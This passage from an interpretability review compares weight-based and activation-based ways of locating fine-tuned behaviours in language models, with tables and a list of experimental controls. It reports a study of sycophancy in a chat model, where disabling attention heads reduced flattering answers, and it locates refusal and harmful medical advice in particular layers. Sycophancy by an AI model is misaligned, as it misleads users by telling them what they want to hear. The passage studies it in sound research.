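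Patching between two models on one prompt avoids this choice, but the result still depends on what the score measures. Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M, then patched the outputs of its 384 attention heads and 24 MLP modules into the original model. The score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, including the token that ends it.

| Test | Gain recovered by the top 5 components | Gain recovered by the top 16 | Share of the gain from the end token |
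|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 34% | 69% | 6% |

On the first two tests, the improvement seems to be concentrated in a handful of components. But most of that improvement came from learning when to stop, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test stayed near chance. On the math problems, where the end token hardly mattered, the improvement was much more spread out. The five components on the first test may therefore carry the signal to stop and have little to do with knowledge.

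Patching was not much help in choosing layers to train, either. When Asiaee trained small LoRA updates on math in selected layers, the layers chosen by patching gave an average final loss of 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for spreading the same number of trainable weights over all 24 layers. On the other two tests, the chosen layers did slightly better than random ones, but by less than the variation between runs. The comparison is not quite fair to patching, because Asiaee chose layers by the scores of their attention heads even though MLP modules had scored higher.

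### What can go wrong with probes

Retraining a probe on shuffled labels, known as a control task, can show that the probe is memorizing, but not whether the model uses the information. In the two-layer example, a probe for x would pass this check in the base model, even though the model's output doesn't depend on x.

The researcher who repaired the medical advice also compared probes with interventions in a study of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in a 28-layer chat model. Probes separated sycophantic from ordinary prompts best at layer 21. But disabling nine attention heads in layers 10 to 16 and three slices of MLP modules cut the share of sycophantic answers from 97% to 78%, while the score on control questions fell only from 98% to 95%. The probe probably worked best where the results of earlier steps had accumulated, several layers after the components that contributed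 much to the sycophancy.

Researchers could in principle combine probing with weight experiments by probing the hybrid models. Sigrist and Waldis (2025) did something similar in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*. They merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with its math and code versions using five methods, then tested what the merged models represented about language with more than 160 probing tasks. Many merged models carried more information about word forms and sentence structure than either parent, but their scores on ordinary benchmarks mostly fell between the parents' scores or below them.

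This supports the distinction between having information and using it. The strongest correlations between probing results and benchmark scores were for word forms and sentence structure, and these were only 0.14 to 0.33. With only five merges of each of two pairs, plus a few parent models, correlations of this size could be due to chance. The result adds no evidence about location, because the probes covered only the last layer.

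### A short list of controls

A few inexpensive checks would have settled many of the doubts about the experiments on individual behaviors:

- Transplant and revert the same layers, because a location needs both results.
- Compare the chosen layers with several random sets that have the same number of weights, similar depths and, ideally, updates of similar size. Without this, a large module will tend to win.
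- Test groups of layers as well as single ones.
- Give every hybrid some unrelated tasks and read its answers, because a multiple-choice score can move a long way while the model's written answers barely change.
- Choose the layers with one set of questions and report the result on another, with enough questions to detect the difference claimed.
- When patching finds a component, revert only that component's weights. If the behavior survives, the component may only be passing on a signal, though another part of the network could also have compensated.
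- Run each probe on the base model too. If it works equally well there, fine-tuning did not create what it detects.
- Try the whole procedure on a model in which training changed only one known module. If the method points somewhere else, its results on ordinary models need a different interpretation.

The last check is rare. It is also quite cheap, since a LoRA update confined to one module takes little computing power to train.

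### The behaviors compared

Factual knowledge is hard to put in a single row because newer studies partly disagree with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing doesn't predict where edits work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two diffusion models and two matching ordinary ones, tracing and editing both pointed to the MLP modules of the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. *Behemoth* (2026), which used invented facts, found that patching identified the best blocks for ROME edits but not for fine-tuning, which did less damage to other facts when applied to the last blocks. The agreement between tracing and editing may therefore depend on the editing method.

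Most rows in the table compare studies of different models, so a disagreement may come from the models rather than the methods. Instruction following is the fairest comparison, because Sun and colleagues used the same models, prompts and score for both methods.

| Behavior | Location suggested by weights | Location suggested by activations | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from math and reasoning training | Mostly middle layers, but more spread out after distillation | Middle layers in one study, late layers in another | Partly |
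| Language used for reasoning | Later layers, after about layer 22 of 36 | Last 10 of 80 layers | Roughly, but at different depths |
| Seeing | Early layers | Early and middle layers | Mostly |
| Reasoning about images | No clear location | Middle and late layers | Unclear |
| Refusal | Many layers, with a slight advantage for layers 8 to 11 | Middle layers, such as 12 to 22 of 32 | Not closely |
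| Instruction following | Neurons in early layers | Attention heads in middle layers | No |
| Facts | Many depths, with late layers important for some inferences | MLP modules in early to middle layers, less clearly when the subject is swapped | Partly |
| Memorized wrong labels | Different layers in different networks | Last few layers, according to probes | No |
| Style in images | High-resolution layers in StyleGAN, block 5 in SDXL | Block 5 in SDXL, according to prompt swaps | Yes, but the prompt test decided which blocks to train |
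| Style in text | Middle layers, on indirect evidence | Middle layers in most studies | Roughly, over a wide range |
| Harmful medical advice | MLP modules, reportedly the only part that training changed | 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 of 28 | No |
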